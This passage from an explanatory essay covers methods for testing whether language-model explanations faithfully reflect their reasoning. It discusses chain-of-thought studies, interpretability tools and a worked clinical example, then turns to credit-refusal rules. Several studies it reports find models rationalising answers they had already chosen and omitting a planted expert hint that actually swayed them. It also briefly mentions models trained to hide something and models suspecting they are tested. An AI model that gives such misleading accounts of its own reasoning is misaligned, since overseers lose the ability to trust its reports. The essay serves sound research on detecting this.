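In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning that defends an answer the model already favours. They gave models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that answers "no" to one should answer "yes" to the other.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs. When the researchers reversed the question, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. If the model rejected "yes" the first time because it compared the hemispheres, the same comparison should have led it to answer "yes"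 the second time.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between them and its errors matched a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to questions of that type. By this strict definition, the rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These are no longer leading models, but the low rates for the reasoning models suggest that contradictions this blatant were already rare in them.

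To check whether the tendency existed before the reasoning began, the researchers took Llama 3.3-70B's hidden states from when it processed the prompt and trained probes on them to predict how often the model would answer "yes" to each type of question. On subjects left out of its training, the best probe explained about 67 per cent of the variation between types, though this figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best of many layers and positions. The probe predicts a tendency for a whole type of question, so it doesn't show that the model had already chosen its answer to a particular one. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest altering the states along the probe's direction to see whether the tendency causes the answers.

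The researchers also consider an innocent explanation, that reversing a question makes the model recall different facts. In the typical model with enough unfaithful pairs to analyse, the argument changed but the facts didn't in 18 per cent of those pairs, which different recall can't explain. In 52 per cent, only the facts changed. The researchers interpret this as selective use of facts, but different recall could also explain it.

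A tester can adapt the method to the clinical note by telling the model that the patient has either flu or pneumonia. The tester then asks "Is it flu?" in one conversation and "Is it pneumonia?" in another. If the model answers "no" to both, and cites the missing chills only when rejecting pneumonia, the missing chills don't adequately explain why it rejected pneumonia.

The experts in Shen and colleagues' study looked for signs of rationalisation in the text itself. They classified about 42 per cent of the unfaithful reasoning as written to justify an answer already chosen. Within this group, 42.0 per cent of the cases focused on the chosen answer and neglected the others or treated them superficially. Another 25.5 per cent gave an incomplete or perfunctory analysis of the options the model didn't choose.

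In one example, a model had to name an ethnic group whose people love dancing. It discussed three options about the Irish and then rejected the fourth, which said that there is no group in which everyone loves dancing. The model said this option contradicted the question's premise. The experts labelled the reasoning unfaithful, and the fourth option was correct. But the model may have rejected it for the reason it gave.

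The experts' labels are better evidence that an explanation treats alternatives poorly than that it is unfaithful. A model that never seriously considered pneumonia could be marked down for truthfully saying little about it, and a model that invented a careful comparison could pass. The experts' close agreement shows only that they applied the same standard.

### Reasoning by elimination

Asking a model to pick out the wrong option makes it reject an alternative explicitly. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and two families of open models on questions with two options, so identifying the wrong option also identified the right one. Every model was less accurate when asked for the wrong option, and the smaller ones often did worse than guessing. With written reasoning, GPT-3.5 reached the same answer by choosing and by eliminating on 76 to 86 per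 cent of questions, depending on the dataset. When asked for the right option twice, it gave the same answer 95 to 98 per cent of the time. So a model that chooses flu over pneumonia won't necessarily reject pneumonia when asked to eliminate an option.

Newer models are more consistent. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) asked 31 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to list the options they thought were wrong. Within a family, larger models and those that reasoned before answering were less likely to list the option they had chosen when asked directly for the right answer.

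*StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that two smaller models were about as accurate when told to eliminate options as when not, but they often got different questions right. Of the general-knowledge questions that Qwen2.5-7B got right by at least one method, it got only about 75 per cent right by both. The two prompts also produced different hidden states in the middle layers, and swapping these states between prompts changed some answers. The instruction to eliminate therefore affects the computation, but the states might contain information only about the instruction, not the rejected options.

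*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested vision-language models by having them reject three options and keep the one that remained. Their reasons for rejection sounded plausible but often had no clear basis in the image or text. The procedure also lowered accuracy in every model and strengthened the models' preference for longer options.

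Showing a model the answer options can change how it reasons. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what characters in a story believe. When the options were visible, the models often searched for superficial justifications for them, and removing the options improved accuracy. Similarly, a prompt that lists flu and pneumonia can lead the model to discuss pneumonia, so a tester should also ask for a diagnosis without naming any illnesses and see whether pneumonia still comes up.

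### Can a late account be accurate?

If a model answers "flu" and only then explains why it rejected pneumonia, the explanation may still be faithful. The model can compare the two illnesses in its hidden states before it writes anything, and the later explanation can describe that comparison correctly. Even if a probe shows that the model favoured flu before its written reasoning began, it may have formed that preference by weighing flu against pneumonia.

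If the account is accurate, the option scores or hidden states before the answer should show signs that the model considered pneumonia. Adding chills to the symptoms should also bring pneumonia's score closer to flu's. But the account could match this evidence by luck, because pneumonia is an obvious alternative to flu.

A better test uses patient notes for which the model's actual runner-up is unusual, such as measles where most doctors would think of pneumonia. The tester checks which illness the model's explanation lists as rejected, then gives a second model the same note and answer and asks it to write the explanation. If the actual runner-up appears as the rejected illness more often in the first model's explanations than in the second's, the first model's explanations contain information about its processing that the note and the answer don't supply.

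For stronger evidence, the tester could replace the model's representation of pneumonia with one of measles before the model answers, much as the Anthropic researchers replaced planned rhymes. If the answer is still flu but the explanation now says "I considered measles", the explanation depends on the altered state. The model might mention measles just because the intervention made the word more likely, so the tester should also inject measles after the answer, when the model can no longer have weighed it. If the explanation is accurate, the early injection should change it much more than the late one does.

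## Do the model's internal states bear out the reason it gives?

An insertion test can show that adding chills to a note reduces flu's lead over pneumonia, but it doesn't examine the network's internal states. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) objected that behavioural tests of explanations measure *self-consistency* (whether what a model writes agrees with what it does) rather than faithfulness. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) take up this objection in *NeuroFaith*. For example, when they changed a question about Carol Chomsky's father to one about her spouse's father, a model correctly changed its answer to William Chomsky. Its explanation mentioned her husband, so it would pass a test that looks for the inserted words, such as that of Atanasova and colleagues. But the explanation said her husband was Morris Halle, while the model's hidden states indicated Noam Chomsky.

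The objection is weaker against an insertion test with matched controls, which measures whether the cited absence affected the answer. But the test can't distinguish a network that detects the absence of chills from one that favours flu by default and reacts only when chills are present.

An insertion test also can't show whether the model based a correct explanation on its own processing or on what it learned from medical textbooks. A tester who looks inside the network can therefore ask whether the model used the absence of the cited feature to reach its answer, and whether its explanation drew on the computation that produced that answer.

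### Scoring the concepts that an explanation cites

Bhan and colleagues' method, NeuroFaith, has three steps. A second language model lists the concepts that the explanation cites. The researchers then measure the importance of each concept within a chosen set of layers and token positions. Finally, they compute

faithfulness = (number of cited concepts with positive importance) / (number of cited concepts).

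The researchers measure importance differently for different tasks. Some questions need an intermediate step. To name the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*, for example, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then answer "Sweden". If the explanation names Bergman, the researchers check whether his name appears when a tool called Patchscopes turns the hidden states at the film's title into text. The explanation scores 1 if the name appears and 0 if it doesn't.

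When Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters answered such questions correctly, 48, 61 and 69 per cent of their explanations, respectively, were faithful by this measure. In 15 to 20 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model, the explanation gave the right intermediate step but Patchscopes did not find it. Bhan and colleagues call these models "explainer parrots". That may be too harsh, because they searched only one token position and a few layers, and a model could have computed the step elsewhere.

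For classification, Bhan and colleagues represent a concept as a direction, found by subtracting average hidden states as in Marks and Tegmark's probes. They subtract a growing share of this direction from the hidden states, from none to all of it, and fit a straight line to the probability of the model's answer. If the answer becomes less probable as they remove the concept, the concept supported it. The printed formula uses the line's slope as the concept's importance, but the slope is negative for a supporting concept, so its sign has to be reversed to give the score they intend.

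Average faithfulness across four models ranged from 55 to 96 per cent on correctly classified news stories and from 53 to 95 per cent on contract clauses. It did not rise steadily with model size. On news stories, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma scored 96 per cent, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored 74 per cent.

Bhan and colleagues cite as evidence for their method, NeuroFaith, that it marks "companies" as an unfaithful reason for classifying a story as world news. But this judges the method by how plausible its verdict seems, and a classifier might really rely on company names. Their comparison with other tests is better evidence. They checked whether explanations rated faithful were a better guide to which step of the reasoning had failed or taken an unusual route, and NeuroFaith did best in 6 of 9 comparisons.

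### How a true absence reason can fail the score

The score assumes that a cited concept supports the answer by being present. In the earlier linear model, overnight onset adds 1 to flu's lead over pneumonia, chills subtract 3 and sputum subtracts 2. The patient fell ill overnight and has no chills or sputum, so the lead is 1. The model's explanation is "flu rather than pneumonia, because it came on overnight and there are no chills and no sputum", and all three reasons are true.

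We can apply NeuroFaith's procedure to flu's lead if we assume that the hidden states behave in the same linear way. Subtracting the direction for overnight onset lowers the lead from 1 to 0, so onset has positive importance. Subtracting the direction for chills from a state that already lacks them pushes the state further from chills and raises the lead from 1 to 4. Doing the same for sputum raises the lead from 1 to 3. Chills and sputum therefore have negative importance, and the explanation scores one third even though it is completely true, because only one of the three features it cites has positive importance.

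In Bhan and colleagues' classification experiments, the second language model looks for a concept in the explanation only if the input contained that concept. Citing concepts missing from the input therefore doesn't affect the score.

The method's treatment of stated absences is less clear. The instructions cover whether the explanation mentions the concept and whether the concept is relevant to the answer, but they don't distinguish citing chills from citing their absence. An explanation containing "no chills" would probably count as citing chills, and the method would then test whether chills supported flu. The concepts in these experiments were mostly topics, such as "financial markets" and "termination rights", so this problem probably had little effect on the published scores. For the same reason, the scores provide no evidence about reasons that cite an absence.

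A version that handles both kinds of reason needs to know which way each concept should push. Let E(c) be flu's lead with concept c present minus its lead with c absent. Let s(c) be +1 if the explanation cites the concept's presence and −1 if it cites its absence. Then

signed faithfulness = share of cited concepts for which s(c) × E(c) is positive.

In the example, E is 1 for onset, −3 for chills and −2 for sputum. Multiplying by the signs gives 1, 3 and 2, so the explanation scores 1. To measure E for a missing symptom, the tester adds the symptom's direction to the hidden states instead of subtracting it. The direction for chills should come from notes that distinguish a patient having chills from a mere mention of the word.

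### Present, attributable, movable and used

A positive product is still weak evidence, because almost any change to a hidden state moves the output slightly. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) distinguishes four properties that researchers often run together. Information can be *present* in the hidden states. An effect can be *attributable* to a few parts of the network. The effect can be *movable*, meaning that copying states from one run to another changes the output. Finally, the network can *use* the information, which doesn't follow from any of the other three properties.

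Eftekharizadeh tested whether models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet in their explanations, two of the models attributed the answer to the expert in less than 2 per cent of cases and the third in 6.4 per cent. The explanations alone don't show whether the model ignored the expert's opinion while explaining or used it without mentioning it. To find out, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed, altered hidden states and measured how the first word of the explanation changed. Three controls from this work would suit almost any test of this kind.

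The *donor control* separates the effect of copying particular information from the effect of copying anything at all. Copying states from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it moved the explanation's word probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying states from a run in which the expert had chosen a different option moved them by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting outside states, whatever the expert had chosen. In the flu case, a tester who copies a state from a note with chills should also copy one from a note with dry skin for comparison.

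The *scrambled-label control* compares a direction with one that the same procedure fits to scrambled labels. In Llama 3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found directions that recovered the expert's choice from hidden states almost perfectly. Erasing them had the largest effect in the study, larger than that of random directions drawn to match the spread of the hidden states. A researcher using only the random directions as a control would have accepted the result, but directions fitted to scrambled labels for the expert's choice reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. For chills, the tester would shuffle the labels "chills" and "no chills" among the training notes, fit a new direction and use it in the same way as the original.

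The *edit-size control* checks how much each intervention changed the hidden state. Erasing a direction removes only what the state already contains along it, so two directions of the same length can produce edits of different sizes. In Llama 3.2-3B, the real and scrambled edits were about the same size. In the smaller Llama 3.2-1B, one result passed the other checks, but the real edit was about three times as large as the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the random one, which alone might explain its larger effect.

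Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these experiments did not establish that the explanations used the expert's opinion. That caution is right, because each edit changed a single direction at one position, and the model could still read the expert's sentence in the prompt. Even the largest effect was only 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the expert's choice. The experiment is more useful as an example of a convincing result failing a good control than as evidence of how models explain themselves.

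### Training that links explanations to answers

Training may create a link between the answer and the explanation. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer to a question would change without a hint. They based the training explanations on the model's behaviour before training and added a penalty to keep its answers close to the original ones, but the answers still drifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time, even though its training examples described only the old behaviour.

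To test whether the model's answers and explanations share a mechanism, the researchers paired questions that had the same hint but differed in whether removing it would change the answer. They copied hidden states from one question to the other, one layer and position at a time, both when the model was answering and when it was explaining. Copies that changed the answer more also tended to change the explanation more, with a correlation of 0.89. In a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations did not follow its new behaviour, the correlation was 0.527.

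This is better evidence of a link than a correct explanation would be, but it doesn't show that the explanation reused the finished decision. Both runs contain the same question, so a position that carries an important part of the question could matter in both runs even if the model worked out the explanation from scratch. A donor control would help here too, using states copied from a different question where the hint mattered equally. If the explanation depends on whether the hint mattered, that part of it should stay the same.

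Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign that such training gives a model special access to its own states. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and also trained each model on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Their data covered thousands of behaviours, while each of Guo and colleagues' models learned about one kind of cue. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that special access may take more training to appear on a broader task.

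Guo and colleagues' models also learned to predict the effect of removing something from the prompt, whereas a model that explains a diagnosis by the absence of chills has to predict the effect of adding them.

### Turning hidden states into sentences

Some tools describe a hidden state in ordinary language, so a tester might hope to read "the patient has no chills, which suggests flu" directly from the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, the *natural language autoencoder*. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. One writes a description of a hidden state, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and the trained autoencoders recover 60 to 80 per cent of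 the variation in the hidden states.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the input, although these usually fit its theme. For example, if a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. The researchers found that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. For a clinical note, fitting the theme is little reassurance, because chills fit a note about flu or pneumonia whether or not the patient has them.

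Testers can also edit the descriptions to intervene on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in a description of a planned rhyme. They rebuilt a hidden state from each version and pushed the model in the direction of the difference, which changed the rhyme about half the time. A tester could change "no chills" to "chills" in a description and see whether the diagnosis changes, using the same controls as for any other direction.

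*Activation oracles* are language models that researchers train to answer questions about another model's hidden states. A tester could ask one whether the patient has chills. But the oracle's own training includes some medicine, so it might detect only that the state concerns flu and guess the answer from that.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such guessing could explain the success of two tools, Patchscopes and LIT. LIT trains a reader model to answer questions about hidden states. The test questions were simple and factual, such as what currency a country uses. Llama 3 answered 64 per cent correctly on average when it read only the original text. LIT, reading the hidden states, also scored 64 per cent, and Patchscopes scored 38. Good results on these questions therefore don't show that a tool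 has extracted anything the text didn't already provide.

Li and colleagues then invented people with made-up names, countries and favourite foods, and taught these facts to the model under study but not to the reader. Both tools scored zero. When only the reader was taught the facts, the tools scored between 12 and 50 per cent, although an accurate description of the other model's knowledge would have scored zero. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most about ten possible answers and Patchscopes got several attempts. But the results are consistent with the reader relying on its own knowledge.

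This also affects NeuroFaith's results on questions with an intermediate step, because those results depend on Patchscopes. If a hidden state represents only the film *Persona*, the model that decodes it may add Ingmar Bergman's name from its own knowledge. Finding the name would then not show that the model being tested had retrieved it when answering the question.

A tester can look for the same problem in the clinical example by giving the reader the text of the note without any hidden states. If the reader mentions missing chills just as often, the hidden states have added nothing. The tester can also use notes that strongly suggest flu but record chills. If the reader still outputs "no chills" for these notes, it is probably inferring this from the diagnosis.

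### Whether these tools improve predictions

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read hidden states help to predict how a model will respond to a changed input, much as Mayne and colleagues tested explanations. Their procedure, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to discover its causes. In one case, Gemma 3-27B misdescribed the range of a function in a computer program in 26 of 30 responses. When the function's inputs were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

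Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions, it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Its score was the chance that it gave a higher probability to an edit that changed the behaviour than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.814 without these tools, 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the natural language autoencoder and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder.

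The tools didn't help when a second model was under study or when other models made the predictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural language autoencoder. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal relation for only three. Similarly, a description containing "no chills" and "flu" would not show that one led to the other.

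Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to dismiss the tools. Anyone who can run the model can try these edits directly. The tools are most useful when no clean edit exists, for instance when researchers want to know whether a model suspected it was being tested. Most of the behaviours were also simple. The predictor could read hidden states but not alter them, since altering them would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The same kinds of tool had also helped in earlier studies of models that researchers had trained to hide something, where the hidden concept often appeared in the tool's output although nothing in the prompt suggested it.

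In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence. The flu example resembles the cases in CHIVE because the tester can edit the note, so it makes sense to run the insertion test first and use the tools mainly to find layers and positions to study.

### If a tool doesn't mention chills

A description that omits chills does not show that the model failed to consider them, but Karvonen and colleagues found that their predictor often reasoned as if it did. When the natural language autoencoder changed the predictor's verdict, more than 80 per cent of the changes were towards "the edit will have no effect", whether or not that was correct. The predictor's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that had none.

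Two of their cases show why an omission is hard to interpret. In one, Gemma recommended a model for a chatbot that cannot generate text. The tool's output contained nothing about the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, and the predictor correctly concluded that a reminder to answer in natural language would not help. In the other, Gemma read a headline about an actor who "gave the crew more than expected" and wrote a story about charity. The tool's output at "crew" contained nothing about charity, so the predictor concluded that changing this word would make no difference, but the charity story disappeared when the researchers replaced "crew" with "fans".

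To judge how much an omission means, the tester needs to know how often the tool mentions the concept when the model uses it and when it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool mentions chills for 60 of 100 notes where experiments show that the model uses them, and for 5 of 100 where it doesn't. If the tester starts by thinking the model is as likely to use chills as not, an output that omits them lowers the probability that it does from 50 to about 30 per cent.

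When a model cites a missing symptom as its reason, even a reliable tool may find no sign of that absence inside the network, because a model that favours flu by default need not represent the missing chills at all. Finding nothing is therefore evidence only against the stronger claim that the network detected the absence, and only if the tester has first shown that the tool can find missing symptoms in notes where the network is known to represent their absence.

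### A complete test of the flu explanation

The following example, with invented numbers, goes through the checks in order. A note records a fever, a cough and a cold, and also includes "no chills", "no sputum" and "no dry skin". The model answers "flu" and explains, "flu rather than pneumonia, because there are no chills and no sputum".

Before running anything, the tester chooses the edits, the controls and how large an effect must be to count. The tester also divides a collection of other notes into three groups, one for finding directions in the hidden states, one for choosing the layer and one for the final test. These steps matter because an effect seen while designing the test may not hold on new questions. In Eftekharizadeh's results for Llama 3.2-1B, erasing the direction for the expert's choice had a clear effect on the questions used to settle the design, but not on the final test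 questions.

The tester then checks that the note records both symptoms as absent and that the model gave pneumonia a meaningful probability. The model assigns 84 per cent to flu and 11 per cent to pneumonia, so flu's logit is about 2 higher than pneumonia's.

The next step is to edit the note. Each edit has a matched control that makes the same kind of change to "no dry skin". This step comes before any work on hidden states because it takes fewer resources and shows how large an effect there is to explain.

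The tester then looks for that effect inside the network. Using the notes set aside for this purpose, the tester finds one direction that leads from "no chills" to "chills" and another that leads from "no chills" to no mention of chills. Each direction has a control, which is fitted to scrambled labels and scaled to change the hidden state by the same amount. The table shows flu's lead after each change and after its control.

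| Change | Lead after the change | Lead after the control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note: "no chills" becomes "chills" | −1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Note: "no chills" deleted | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Note: "no sputum" becomes "sputum" | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Hidden state: from "no chills" to "chills" | −0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Hidden state: from "no chills" to unmentioned | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

Chills would have reversed the choice between flu and pneumonia, and changing the hidden state reproduces about four-fifths of that effect. The doctor's denial of chills contributed much less. Deleting it reduces flu's lead by only 0.4 more than the control does, and removing it from the hidden state reduces the lead by 0.3. The network used the denial, but the diagnosis depended mostly on the patient not having a symptom that would have strongly favored pneumonia.

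The last check concerns the explanation. The tester keeps the answer "flu" and leaves the hidden states for the words of the note unchanged. At the position where the model produced its answer, the tester substitutes the state from a run on the note with chills. The model answered "pneumonia" in that run, so the substitution might alter the explanation just by introducing a different diagnosis. As a control, the tester substitutes a state from a run on a note that still says "no chills" but reports an X-ray showing pneumonia, which also leads the model to answer "pneumonia".

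Of 100 explanations in each condition, 82 cite the missing chills when the tester changes nothing, 74 when the tester substitutes the control state, and 49 when the tester substitutes the state from the note with chills. The 25-point difference between the two substitutions is nearly four standard errors, so the explanation seems to depend partly on what the state behind the answer contained about chills. If the two substitutions had given the same result, the model might have produced its explanation just by rereading the note.

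Other combinations of results would have led to different conclusions. In the table, "yes" means that the effect clearly exceeded its control.

| Does adding chills to the note reduce flu's lead? | Does the same change to the hidden state reduce it? | Does the explanation depend on the state behind the answer? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The reason is true, and the explanation drew on the computation behind the answer. |
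| yes | yes | no | The reason is true, but the model may have worked it out afterwards from the note or from medical knowledge. |
| yes | no | not tested | Chills would have changed the answer, but the tester has not found how the network handles them. |
| no | yes | not tested | The direction can change the answer, but probably carries something other than the patient's chills. |
| no | no | not tested | The reason is probably false, provided that the test could have detected a meaningful effect. |

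An explanation in the second row is still faithful because it accurately describes what affected this answer. But a model that works out its reasons after answering may give the same reason for a patient whose diagnosis depended on something else, so the tester should repeat the insertion test on more notes before trusting the model's explanations in general.

Because the table uses flu's lead over pneumonia, its verdicts concern the contrastive reason.

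The missing sputum has so far had almost no effect. Before rejecting that part of the explanation, the tester should add sputum to the version of the note that already has chills, in case the two symptoms work together. If flu's lead still barely changes, the model should have said only "flu rather than pneumonia, because there are no chills".

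## Which comparison should count? The case of loan refusals

"Flu rather than pneumonia" names the diagnosis that the model rejected. Many explanations name no alternative, and the result of testing them can depend on which comparison the tester chooses. This can matter for credit refusals in the United States, where lenders must give reasons and often cite something the applicant lacks, such as a long credit history. About a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit developed with a group of banks.

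### The reasons a lender must give

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these reasons to be specific. The trade association America's Credit Unions points out in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* that a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

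The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for Regulation B, also publishes an official interpretation of it. *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In effect, these rules require explanations to be faithful, whether or not they are plausible. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness.

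Under the interpretation, a lender can't give missing information as its reason for refusing an application that contains enough information for a decision. This rule could conflict with the demand for accuracy if a scoring model marks applicants down for a blank field. The lender is also allowed to name a factor without its direction, for example "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant may then be unable to tell whether the reason cites an absence. As FinRegLab notes, "number of credit lines" could mean too few or too many.

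If a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose it. But a scoring system combines many factors, so the lender needs a way to select the principal ones. The CFPB allows the lender to select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

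These rules survived two recent changes. In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued circulars about complex algorithms. One told lenders not to rely on the CFPB's checklist of sample reasons when those reasons didn't accurately describe the decision. The agency withdrew the circulars in 2025, then amended Regulation B in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule removes the "effects test" (which allowed claims of discrimination based on a practice's results), narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule leaves the duty to give reasons in place.

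### One applicant, three comparisons

Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 180. The table gives invented scores for an applicant with 160 points and for three possible comparisons. The numbers in brackets show how far the applicant falls short of each comparison.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Average barely approved applicant | Highest possible score |
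|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 15 | 50 (35) | 25 (10) | 80 (65) |
| Use of available credit | 30 | 45 (15) | 55 (25) | 70 (40) |
| Payment record | 70 | 55 (−15) | 62 (−8) | 80 (10) |
| Recent applications for credit | 45 | 40 (−5) | 40 (−5) | 50 (5) |
| Total | 160 | 190 (30) | 182 (22) | 280 (120) |

When this person is compared with the average applicant, their main problem is a short credit history. When they are compared with people who barely passed, it is using too much of their available credit, because those people also tend to have short histories but use less of their credit. In the last comparison, which some lenders use according to FinRegLab, the short history is again the main problem, and a better-than-average payment record becomes a small reason for refusal.

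An insertion test gives no basis for choosing between these reasons. Giving the applicant an average credit history raises the total to 195, which is enough for approval, while giving them average use of credit raises it only to 175. With the barely approved group's values, the longer history raises the total to 170 and the lower use of credit raises it to 185. The test supports whichever reason the chosen comparison produced, because "adding the missing history" is undefined until the tester chooses how much history to add.

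If a letter listed both reasons, the choice between the CFPB's two comparisons would affect only the order of the reasons. The choice matters more when there are many factors and the letter lists only a few. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to measure how often the main reason for a refusal changes. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. When they chose the 50 most similar to the applicant instead of a random 50, the main reason changed for 32 per cent of applicants. When they kept the comparison group the same but replaced the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation, it changed for only about 7 per cent.

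They also describe one applicant, chosen as an extreme case, who had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 per cent of the available credit. The random group also used 53 per cent on average, so late payments were the main reason. Everyone in the similar group had paid late too, but they used only 27 per cent of their credit on average, so credit use became the main reason. Both groups consisted of barely approved applicants, so the instruction to compare with such applicants still allows different answers.

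The same applicant had a credit history of more than 24 years, yet its length was the second most important reason in the comparison with the random group. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed the simulation so that a longer history meant higher risk for people who used much of their credit. A notice listing "length of credit history" would have been accurate, but most readers would have assumed that the history was too short.

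### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Shanklin and colleagues identify three steps in faithfulness tests that change a model's input: choosing the comparisons, judging the model's response to each one, and combining those judgements into one faithfulness score. Comprehensiveness, for example, uses a single comparison, in which the cited words are deleted, and measures how far the model's score falls. Another measure replaces many random sets of features and calculates the correlation between the falls in the model's score and the importance the explanation gave each set. They show that eight published measures fit this scheme.

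To show that the measures can conflict, they construct a model with four features that scores 20 when all four are present. The table compares three explanations of that score. Infidelity here measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of removing each feature alone. Sufficiency keeps only the explanation's two highest-ranked features, while comprehensiveness removes only those two.

| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
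|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best by one measure. A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone lowers the score by only 2 or 1, so A ranks them last. But removing both lowers it by 19, which is why C does best on comprehensiveness.

Each measure here correctly calculates a different quantity. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be faithful is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation means. A list of features might mean that the answer depended on them, or that they would have been enough to produce it.

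### The Wells Fargo procedure

Shanklin and colleagues apply their scheme to a method for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed the method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later filed a patent application. The method starts with a reference profile that the model would approve. It calculates the gap in the log-odds of default between the applicant and this profile, then uses Shapley values to divide that gap among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons.

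According to Shanklin and colleagues, the lending setting justifies using a reference close to the pass mark. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and one of the CFPB's two comparisons uses people who barely passed. Such a reference also shows applicants where they fell short.

The procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues' example uses a much stronger one, built from the 75th percentile of each factor. The model gives this profile a 1.6 per cent chance of default and the refused applicant a 29.4 per cent chance, against a cut-off of 25 per cent. In log-odds, the applicant is 0.22 above the cut-off and 3.24 above the reference, so the procedure explains a gap nearly 15 times as large as the one that led to the refusal. It attributes 59 per cent of the larger gap to the length of the applicant's credit history and 36 per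 cent to credit inquiries.

There are practical arguments for a more distant reference. The nearest point at which the model would approve differs for each applicant, which Nair and colleagues think may be hard to explain to customers, and that point can only be estimated. FinRegLab points out that a comparison with the highest possible score stays the same when the lender moves its pass mark. The CFPB also accepts the average of all applicants as a reference, so the law permits a nearby reference but does not require one.

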